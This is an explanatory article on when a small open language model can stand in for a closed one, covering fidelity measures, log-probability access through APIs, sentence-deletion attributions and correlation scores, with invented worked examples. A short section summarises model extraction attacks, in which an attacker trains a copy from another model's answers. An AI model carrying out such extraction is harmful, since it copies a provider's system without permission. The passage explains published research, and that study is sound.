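# When Can a Smaller Open Language Model Explain a Closed One, and How Is the Fidelity of the Explanation Measured?

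## Why would anyone explain a closed language model by studying an open one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through a company's website or programming interface and have no copy of the program, so they cannot look inside it to see why it gave a certain answer. Researchers and auditors often study another model instead, usually a smaller one that anyone can download, and assume that what they learn also holds for the model they care about. The model whose behaviour needs explaining is called the target, and the separate language model that people study in its place is called the surrogate.

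The assumption is convenient, and people seldom check it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) ask when measurements on an open model justify claims about a closed one. Knowing what a language model computes, and how little of that computation outsiders can see, helps explain why the answer isn't obvious.

### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model then predicts the next token using only *z*, the final vector at the end of the text.

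The model also stores one vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. To score a candidate token *t*, it multiplies *z* and *u<sub>t</sub>* entry by entry and adds up the products. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A step called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary:

$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(z \cdot u_s)}$$

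The logarithm of this probability is the token's log-probability. It equals the token's score minus a constant that is the same for every token. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, log-probabilities are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable token. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, gives an example in which the model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" gets a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

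The stored numbers used in this computation, both the token vectors and the far more numerous values inside the layers, are the model's weights, or parameters. Somebody who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, record *z* and every vector that came before it, change one of those vectors partway through and see whether the answer changes. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model produces its answers internally, depends on this kind of access. A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. Chlenski and colleagues still had to use hosted copies of the Llama models with 70 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to run them. This limit is one reason why the models that researchers examine internally tend to be small.

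### What an interface returns

A closed model is one whose weights the provider does not release. Users send text to an application programming interface (API), which runs the model on the provider's machines and returns text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the token the model chose and for a short list of likely alternatives. Google Cloud documents a list of up to 20, and xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference for its Grok models, sets the limit at eight. The API returns no log-probabilities for other tokens, and the provider does not share the scores, the final vector or anything computed before it.

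Those few log-probabilities are the only graded signal an outsider gets about a closed model, and by late 2026 several providers had withdrawn them from their newer models. xAI's API silently ignores requests for them on Grok 4.20 and all newer models. Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but the log-probability field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Chlenski and colleagues left Claude out of their experiments because it does not give users log-probabilities.

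OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their log-probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but Terra's default effort is medium, so its log-probabilities can't be measured in the mode it normally runs in.

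Google's position is less clear. Google Cloud still lists the log-probability parameters without restricting them to particular models. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why they had stopped working and was told that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that two Gemini 3 previews had begun to return an error message saying that the model does not support the feature, and somebody added that log-probabilities had just stopped working on 2.5 too. The error message agrees with the reply J_Kvt received, so the reference page is probably out of date for Gemini 3.

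Chlenski and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's GPT-5 family because it exposed no log-probabilities. That fits the original GPT-5 models, but not entirely their successors. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off. For a time, 5.2 and 5.4 returned a server error when users requested two or more candidates per position. This was a problem because comparing "Yes" with "No" requires two candidates.

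Chlenski and colleagues tested three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all well behind the frontier by the end of 2026. They built their measures around short lists of log-probabilities because, they reasoned, many frontier providers return them. GPT-6 Astra, Claude and the recent Grok models do not. An outsider sees only a "Yes" or a "No" from these models, and would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers to estimate how likely each one is.

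### Deleting one sentence at a time

Suppose somebody gives a model this (invented) passage of four sentences:

1. The Ansel Bridge opened in 1931.
2. Its deck has two lanes for road traffic.
3. The city closed it to cars in 2009.
4. Cyclists and walkers still cross it every day.

Suppose the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question "Is the Ansel Bridge closed to cars?", and it gives "Yes" a probability of 95% and "No" 5%. The log-odds are the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which is 2.94 here. They are positive when the model favours "Yes", negative when it favours "No", and zero when the two are equally likely.

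To find out which sentence the answer depends on, one can delete a sentence, ask again and measure how much the log-odds change. This deletion is called an ablation, and the sentence's attribution is the original log-odds minus the new log-odds. Without sentence 3, the model might give "Yes" a probability of only 40%, which makes the log-odds −0.41 and the attribution 3.35. An attribution can also be negative. The mention of two traffic lanes is evidence against the bridge being closed, so deleting it raises the probability of "Yes".

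Now put a second model next to the first. The numbers are as invented as the bridge.

| Sentence deleted | Target: log-odds | Target: attribution | Surrogate: log-odds | Surrogate: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.94 | – | 2.59 | – |
| 1 (opened in 1931) | 2.94 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.00 |
| 2 (two lanes) | 3.89 | −0.95 | 2.75 | −0.16 |
| 3 (closed in 2009) | −0.41 | 3.35 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| 4 (cyclists and walkers) | 2.31 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 2.39 |

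Both models answer "Yes" with similar confidence. The target's answer depends on the sentence about the closure, while the surrogate's depends mostly on the mention of cyclists and walkers, as if it had inferred from them that cars do not use the bridge. Anyone who looked only at the surrogate would report the wrong sentence as the reason for the target's answer, and comparing the two answers would not reveal the mistake.

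Attribution here means the effect of a change in the input on the output. Chlenski and colleagues stress that it is not a complete account of the mechanism in between. Measuring it does not require access to the model's weights. If an API returns log-probabilities, one can ablate a closed model directly, with one extra query for each deletion. Chlenski and colleagues did this kind of ablation on BoolQ, a public collection of yes/no questions about short passages, much like the one about the bridge. Its 3,270 validation prompts contained 27,516 sentence-level segments to delete for each model. Deleting single words would have taken 476,154 queries per model, so they settled for a sample of 10,000. Large numbers of deletions are easier to run on a small model on one's own hardware, so a surrogate can be useful even when the target can be ablated directly.

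### Three kinds of stand-in

The literature uses the word "surrogate" for rather different objects, and results about one of them say little about the others.

The simplest is a formula or a decision tree that somebody fits to the target's own outputs. Query the target on many copies of the bridge passage, each with some sentences missing, and then look for a simple rule that reproduces its log-odds. For the invented target above, a decent one would be

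log-odds ≈ −0.1 − 0.9·*s*₂ + 3.3·*s*₃ + 0.6·*s*₄

where each *s* is 1 if the copy contains that sentence and 0 if it does not. The coefficients are the explanation. A fitted approximation of this sort understands no English and is of no use for any other passage, but it comes from the target's behaviour, and one can check it against more of the same behaviour. Chlenski and colleagues count methods such as MExGen and gSmILE, both from 2025, among these "local surrogate methods". To keep things apart, "surrogate" from here on always means a language model, and a formula or tree is a fitted approximation.

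Some open models were trained independently of the closed model they are used to explain. Qwen 2.5, for example, was not adjusted to match GPT-4o. Whether the two rely on the same sentence in a passage has to be tested by experiment. If they do, it is because they learned from similar text with a similar objective, or because the passage leaves little choice about which sentence to use. An independently trained model is attractive because it already exists, can process any passage and has weights that researchers can inspect. Chlenski and colleagues test this case, which is also the one people usually have in mind when they generalise from a small open model to a large closed one.

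An option between these is an open model trained further on the target's outputs until it imitates them. It is still a full language model with its own weights, and its training has covered at least some of the target's behavior. But it is trained to match the target's answers, and a model can learn to give the same answers on a different basis, as the bridge example shows.

### Answers, inputs and internals

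Chlenski and colleagues say that practitioners, safety researchers and auditors are left wondering what an open model can teach them about a closed one, but these groups do not all need the same thing.

A company that deploys a closed model may only want to predict which customer questions it will get wrong. For that, the surrogate only needs to give the same answers with about the same confidence. An auditor checking whether a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's address also needs the surrogate to rely on the same parts of the input. Otherwise, the auditor could wrongly clear a model that uses postcode because the surrogate reaches the same decisions using income. A safety researcher who has found a direction in an open model's vectors that tracks whether it is about to deceive the user would like to say that the closed model has one too. Matching answers and attributions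 would not establish this, because it is a claim about the closed model's internals.

The claim about answers is called prediction fidelity, the claim about parts of the input is called attribution fidelity, and the claim about internals is called mechanistic fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues treat these as increasingly strict tests and hold that a test should require no more access to the target model than its claim needs. Log-probabilities are enough to test the first two, but comparing internals requires the weights of both models.

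Nobody outside the provider can directly check the claim about a closed model's internals. The closest substitute is to compare two open models and hope that the closed one resembles them as much as they resemble each other. How far that hope is justified is unsettled even among open models. Chlenski and colleagues call the transfer of findings from one model to another a known open problem, citing the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), and add that researchers rarely measure it.

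## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

Researchers worried about fidelity long before large language models existed. In the 1990s, they tried to turn small neural networks, which nobody could read, into rules that a human could follow. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes a 1995 framework in which Andrews and colleagues made fidelity one of four criteria for judging such rules.

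### Counting agreements

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) measures an explanation's fidelity as the share of test examples on which it gives the same answer as the network. The explanation is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input that ends in an answer. The program that builds the tree, TREPAN, learns from the network's answers instead of the correct ones, and it can make up new inputs and query the network when it runs short of examples. Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 questions so that people could still read it. They also measured each tree's accuracy, the share of test examples it got right.

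| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The network was wrong on 9.4% of examples, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. The task has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Adding the two error rates therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice, which puts shared mistakes at (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8% of examples. The tree reproduced only 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with 83% for congressional votes by the same calculation. Despite the tree's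 85.7% fidelity, anybody who wanted to know why the promoter network fails would have learned little from it.

### Faithful near one input

A tree of 15 questions has to cover every input the network might meet. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on that. An explanation often can't be completely faithful, they wrote, unless it is a complete description of the model. They asked instead for local fidelity: the explanation should match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the one input that needs explaining. Their method, LIME, looks for the fitted approximation that solves

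$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the model, and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family *G* of readable formulas. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

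Each *z* is an altered copy of the input, and *z*′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, like the *s* terms in the bridge formula. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the formula's, multiplies it by the weight π<sub>x</sub>, and adds up the results. The weight shrinks as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows, at a rate set by the width σ, so heavily cut copies count for less.

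The Ansel Bridge passage shows the trade-off between the two terms. We fit formulas to the full passage and the four copies that each lack one sentence, using log-odds as the output and weighting all of them equally. The formula from earlier, with terms for sentences 2, 3 and 4, is never off by more than 0.09, and its squared errors add up to about 0.01. If the reader will accept only one sentence, the best formula gives 3.02 when sentence 3 is present and −0.41 when it is missing, and the squared errors add up to 1.27. This formula still identifies the right sentence, but it leaves out the traffic lanes and the cyclists. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero up to a fixed number of words and to infinity beyond it, so the loss is used only to choose among formulas within that limit.

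Sometimes no linear formula fits the model well, even near the one input. For example, if a text states the decisive fact twice, deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, but deleting both flips the answer. No sum of separate contributions can reproduce this pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a linear formula may fail in such cases, and suggest estimating its faithfulness on the sampled copies and showing the user the result. Neighbourhood accuracy, which later studies report, is one such score.

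TREPAN and LIME thus use the same idea with different settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation more generally as a simpler description used to answer a chosen set of causal queries about a system, and measures its fidelity by the error in those answers. A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the choice of queries, how they are weighted, which explanations are admissible and how error is measured.

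### Same outputs, different weights

Security researchers arrived at similar definitions by studying model extraction attacks, in which an attacker queries another company's model and trains a copy on its answers. An attacker who wants a useful product needs the copy to be accurate, meaning that it gives correct answers. Using the copy to rehearse an attack on the original requires fidelity, meaning that the copy reproduces the original's answers, including its mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original agree on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. It calls the copy functionally equivalent if their outputs match on every possible input.

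How often two models agree depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier with the same setup and random seeds as the original, so the only remaining source of difference was the slight unpredictability of graphics processors. Agreement was 93.7% on ordinary test images, 73.6% on images altered to fool the original, and 65.7% on random pixels. Attributions depend on how models respond to passages with sentences removed, which are far less unusual than random pixels but still differ from ordinary passages. High agreement on intact passages is therefore only limited evidence that two models' attributions will match.

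If two models are functionally equivalent, meaning their outputs match on every input, whether whole or with parts removed, they must also have the same attributions. Their internal computations can still differ. For example, a ReLU neuron passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling everything that flows into it and halving everything that flows out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons or adding one that never contributes also leaves the outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that input-output behaviour can at best identify a family of equivalent networks, never the particular one.

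### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Few readers would object to sentence 3 as the reason for the surrogate's "Yes", since anyone asked why the Ansel Bridge is closed to cars would point to it. But that explanation would be unfaithful, because the surrogate relied mostly on the cyclists. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

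They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons that human annotators marked as correct, because a model's wrong answers need explaining too.

They also found that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Agreement scores such as Craven and Shavlik's are appealing largely because of this assumption. The two bridge models make the same prediction on the intact passage but different ones when sentences are removed, so the assumption fails if "the same predictions" covers only intact passages. If it also covers every edited version, matching predictions do imply matching attributions, but the ReLU example shows that they still don't imply matching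 internals.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a strict test of faithfulness somewhere, because an approximation loses information by definition. Finding another counterexample therefore achieves little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. A method might be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question answering.

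### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an approximately faithful explanation is not good enough when someone's liberty or health is at stake. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. A fitted approximation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin advises using models that people can read instead.

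Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would compute the same function and therefore have the same complexity.

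Rao's theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation differs from the model on at least one input. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, which has no fixed relation to the number of parameters. A network with 70 billion parameters may compute something that a far smaller network could compute exactly, and no general procedure can determine whether it does, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. So the theorem doesn't show that a small open model must differ from a large closed one. Rao also shows that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be much simpler than the model and still accurate there, which is what LIME relies on.

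Rudin makes the more practical argument that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't trust any of it. This argument is stronger when fidelity is a single average over all cases, and weaker when someone can check the case at hand. The 90% figure may also overstate how often the explanation is right, because an explanation can be wrong even when its output matches the model's.

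Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. This objection is serious because better agreement on the existing records would not remove it. Changing one input while holding the others fixed, then querying the model again, can help.

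Several philosophers reply that a false model can still teach people something true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that a method like LIME computes something different from the model and sometimes gives a different answer, but denies that it therefore provides little understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Real molecules do interact, but in many conditions the interactions hardly affect the pressure, and leaving them out shows which factors matter. LIME likewise leaves out minor features and large changes to the input, so that a rejected loan applicant can see which small change would have mattered.

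The comparison sets a demanding standard. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure, and they have other equations for that case. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. This shifted the blame onto farmers, and the modellers had to remove the simplification. Both cases involve false assumptions, but those in the gas law distort only what makes no difference to the result.

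Sullivan turns this into a test of whether the model's decision stays the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed, in any combination. In the bridge example, suppose somebody studies the surrogate and reports that only the cyclists matter. Deleting sentence 3 from the target's input changes its answer to "No", so the report fails the test after one query. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the test to explanation methods, but judged that LIME and its relative SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, do not reliably pass it. Other researchers had built models in which they hid the most important feature from both methods. Fleisher concedes that such methods often disagree with each other and that successful uses may currently be rare.

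*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which highlighting the relevant parts of chest X-rays made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. That is a good reason to highlight X-rays, but it is not evidence that the highlights are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that would also help its users do better, by marking random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite another study that is more relevant to faithfulness, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

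A readable approximation will usually be wrong somewhere, as Rudin argues, but Fleisher is right that this doesn't make it worthless. Whether a given explanation is useful depends on where its errors fall, which someone has to measure. The idealisation defence is much weaker for a surrogate than for a formula. Physicists left out molecular interactions on purpose, knowing roughly how much error this would introduce. The differences between Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o are accidents of training that nobody designed to bring out anything about GPT-4o, and Qwen is itself too complex to read.

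### Two links, and how their errors add up

Suppose a researcher explains Qwen and offers the result as an explanation of GPT-4o. The explanation may be unfaithful to Qwen, and Qwen may differ from GPT-4o. Measuring how well a LIME explanation fits Qwen, or how often a decision tree agrees with Qwen, tests only whether the explanation is faithful to Qwen.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a similar inference in science, where researchers explain a model to learn about the world. They argue that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation don't show that the world works as the model does, because neither is tested against how the world works. The same argument applies to claims that a target works by the same mechanism as its surrogate. Claims about the input are easier to support.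 Oh and Jin say that interventions on the phenomenon itself are one possible source of the missing evidence, and ablating the target's input is such an intervention.

Even for plain agreement, two good links can make a poor chain. Take 100 yes/no questions. The explanation predicts the surrogate's answer on 90 of them, and the surrogate gives the target's answer on 90. The first link fails on 10 questions and the second on 10. If these are different questions, 20 have a failure somewhere, and the explanation matches the target on the other 80. It can't do worse than that:

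$$\text{agreement end to end} \;\geq\; 0.9 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$$

The explanation can match the target on more than 80% of the questions. When both links fail on the same yes/no question, the two errors cancel, so if the failures coincide completely, the explanation matches the target on all 100. If the failures are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. These figures assume that both links were tested on the same questions. If one person tested the explanation on film reviews and another compared the models on legal questions, even 80% agreement is no longer guaranteed.

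Attributions are graded, so people compare them by correlation, and here the guarantee shrinks much faster. For each deleted sentence, let *E* be the importance that the explanation assigns to it, *S* the surrogate's attribution and *T* the target's, all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose *E* and *S* correlate at 0.8, and so do *S* and *T*. Each of the outer two then splits into a part that follows *S* and a remainder that is uncorrelated with *S*:

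$$E = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,e, \qquad T = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,t$$

The remainders *e* and *t* also have variance 1, and the factor 0.6 is there because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(E,T) = 0.64 + 0.36\,\operatorname{corr}(e,t)$$

The two measured correlations don't restrict the correlation between *e* and *t*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between explanation and target can therefore be anything from 0.28 to 1. It is 0.28 only if the explanation errs in exactly the opposite direction from the target's departures from the surrogate. If the remainders are unrelated, which seems a more natural guess, it is 0.64, but the two measurements guarantee only that it is at least 0.28.

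Chlenski and colleagues report squared correlations, which make the loss look starker: two links of 0.64 guarantee 0.08. For links with correlations *a* and *b*, the lower limit is

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

which is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1 (for positive *a* and *b*). With a squared correlation of 0.4 between surrogate and target, the explanation would need more than 0.6 with the surrogate before anything at all was certain about its relation to the target. If the researcher skips the fitted formula and uses the surrogate's own measured attributions as the explanation, *a* is 1 and the limit is simply *b*. Any remaining error then lies between the two language models.

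## How is explanation fidelity computed from what an API returns?

When the target model is closed, researchers have to test the link between the two language models using the short list of log-probabilities that the API returns. Chlenski and colleagues compute two scores from this list, one for prediction fidelity and one for attribution fidelity.

### Why the unknown constant cancels

Let *u*<sub>true</sub> and *u*<sub>false</sub> be the vectors that a model stores for its two possible answers. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

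$$\log P(\text{true}) = z \cdot u_{\text{true}} - \log \sum_{s} \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so nobody can compute it from a list of 20 tokens. But log *P*(false) contains exactly the same sum, because both probabilities come from the same final vector *z*. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

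The log-odds ℓ are therefore the dot product of *z* with a fixed vector *v*, which equals the projection of *z* onto the direction of *v* multiplied by the length of *v*. An outsider can learn this product without knowing *z* or *v*.

A toy model whose vectors have only two entries might have *u*<sub>true</sub> = (1.5, 1) and *u*<sub>false</sub> = (0.5, −1), so that *v* = (1, 2). If a passage produces *z* = (2, 1), the two scores are 4 and 0, and the log-odds are 4 regardless of the rest of the vocabulary. If deleting a sentence changes *z* to (1, −1), the log-odds fall to −1. This drop of 5 is the dot product of *v* and the decrease in *z*, which is (1, 2). If the deletion had moved *z* by (2, −1) instead, the log-odds would have stayed at 4, because that movement is at right angles to *v*. An attribution therefore measures only how far a deletion moves the final vector along *v*, and since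 real final vectors have thousands of entries, there can be a lot of other movement that it does not detect.

A model can express "true" with several tokens, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each label before taking logarithms. The identity above then holds only approximately, but they found the summed version correlates highly with the single-token one.

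### From deletions to two scores

On BoolQ, the prompt tells the model to use the passage and to respond only with "true" or "false", and the log-odds come from the first token of the reply. In symbols, the attribution of segment *i* of prompt *x* is

$$a_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

The segments include the instruction sentences and the question, so the average BoolQ prompt has more than eight segments. Chlenski and colleagues repeat their comparisons using only the passage sentences because deleting the question removes the task rather than a piece of evidence.

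Both fidelity scores use the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. To compute it, subtract each list's mean from its entries, multiply the results pair by pair and add up the products. Then divide by a term that removes the units:

$$\operatorname{corr}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

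The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. It is near 0 if no straight line helps predict one list from the other. Its square is the share of one list's variance that the best-fitting line accounts for.

With *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the target, the two scores are

$$F_{\text{pred}} = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\ell_S(x),\ \ell_T(x)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{over all prompts } x$$

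$$F_{\text{attr}} = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(a_{S,i}(x),\ a_{T,i}(x)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{over all prompts } x \text{ and segments } i$$

Prediction fidelity compares the models' values of ℓ, while attribution fidelity compares how much ℓ changes when parts of the prompt are deleted. If a model leans towards "true" on a prompt for a reason that no deletion affects, that lean contributes to ℓ but cancels out of every attribution. The two scores therefore measure different kinds of agreement, rather than the same agreement at two levels of detail, and a gap between them needs some care to interpret.

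### A worked example

Suppose both models read an invented passage of three sentences and both answer "true".

| Sentence deleted | Target: log-odds | Target: attribution | Surrogate: log-odds | Surrogate: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The target's answer depends on sentence 2 and changes to "false" when that sentence is removed. The surrogate's answer never changes, but it comes closest to changing when sentence 1 is removed.

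The target's attributions have a mean of 1.9, so they differ from it by −1.4, 3.1 and −1.7. The surrogate's have a mean of 0.8 and differ from it by 1.0, −0.3 and −0.7. The products are −1.40, −0.93 and 1.19, which add up to −1.14. The squared differences add up to 14.46 for the target and 1.58 for the surrogate, so

$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{-1.14}{\sqrt{14.46 \times 1.58}} \approx -0.24, \qquad \operatorname{corr}^2 \approx 0.06$$

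The surrogate's attributions account for about 6% of the variance in the target's, although the two models give the same answer. Prediction fidelity can't be computed here, because one prompt gives only one pair of log-odds. Two prompts wouldn't help much, because a line can always be drawn through two points.

### What the squared correlation leaves out

The correlation in the example is negative, but squaring it removes the sign. A surrogate with attributions of −0.5, −5.0 and −0.2 would score a perfect 1 against this target, even though it treats the target's main evidence for "true" as evidence for "false". Such a reversal is unlikely over thousands of deletions but can easily happen in a small test, so the sign is worth reporting as well.

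Squared correlation also ignores scale, and this omission is deliberate. On BoolQ, GPT-4.1's log-odds exceed 30 in magnitude, while those of Llama 3.1-8B stay below 10. If one model's attributions are always a third of another's, the two models weigh the sentences in the same proportions, but subtracting one set from the other would misleadingly show a large disagreement. The models' internal vectors don't share a unit of length, so they have no natural scale for comparison.

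This choice limits what readers can conclude from a high score. Predicting whether deleting a sentence would flip the target's answer requires attributions in the target's units, and the surrogate can provide these only after someone has measured the conversion factor on the target.

The score also doesn't depend on the means, which matters more for attributions than for log-odds because an attribution of zero indicates no effect. In the example, surrogate attributions of −4.5, 0.0 and −4.8 would also score 1 against the target because each is 5 lower than the target's, even though the surrogate's attribution for the decisive sentence is zero.

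### Thousands of deletions, one number

A correlation computed from three sentences is very unreliable. If two models' attributions were unrelated random draws from a bell curve, their squared correlation over *n* segments would average 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for three sentences and still 0.14 for eight. Chlenski and colleagues therefore put the segments of all prompts into one list and compute a single correlation, which is called pooling.

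Pooling gives more weight to prompts with many segments and to segments with large effects. Suppose the example also includes a second invented prompt, on which both models answer "false". The target's attributions for its three sentences are −6.0, −0.4 and 0.1, and the surrogate's are −3.0, −0.2 and 0.0. The first value is negative for both models because deleting that sentence, the decisive one, makes "true" more likely. Over all six sentences in the two prompts, the squared correlation is 0.60, and the first sentence of the second prompt supplies about four fifths of the numerator. The pooled score does not show that the surrogate picks the wrong sentence on the first prompt.

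A pooled score could also be high because some prompts make both models sensitive to everything. Chlenski and colleagues checked this by subtracting each prompt's mean from its attributions, and no median moved by more than 0.05. To estimate a score's uncertainty, they resampled the prompts with replacement 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's segments together, and recomputed the score each time. Resampling individual segments would have understated the uncertainty, because segments from the same prompt aren't independent.

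Rank correlation replaces each number with its position in the order from largest to smallest and then correlates the positions, so a few huge values can't dominate the result. In the three-sentence example, the target's order is 2, 1, 3 and the surrogate's is 1, 2, 3, which gives a rank correlation of +0.5, compared with an ordinary correlation of −0.24. The two models disagree about the most important sentence but agree about the least important, and that agreement counts for more in the rank correlation.

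A weakness of ranks is that most attributions are close to zero, and their order is largely noise. When Chlenski and colleagues ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same deletions, the attributions from different runs correlated at .953, but their ranks correlated at only .869. Ordinary correlation therefore suits attributions better, even though the differences in scale between models seem to be a reason to use ranks.

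An auditor may care only about which sentence mattered most. Chlenski and colleagues count how often the two models share the same top passage sentence, meaning the one whose deletion changes the log-odds most in either direction. Chance agreement is one in *N* for a passage of *N* sentences. The surrogate in the example scores zero. The measure is easy to understand and can't be inflated by a few large values, but it treats a near-tie the same as a large error.

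For longer inputs, comparing only the top sentence is too coarse. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses a statistical test to find the target's outliers, the few pieces of text with unusually large attributions, and measures how high the surrogate ranks them. The score, average precision, is 1 if the surrogate ranks all the outliers above the rest of the text. If sentence 2 is the only outlier in the example, the score is 0.5, because the surrogate ranks that sentence second.

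### More than two answers

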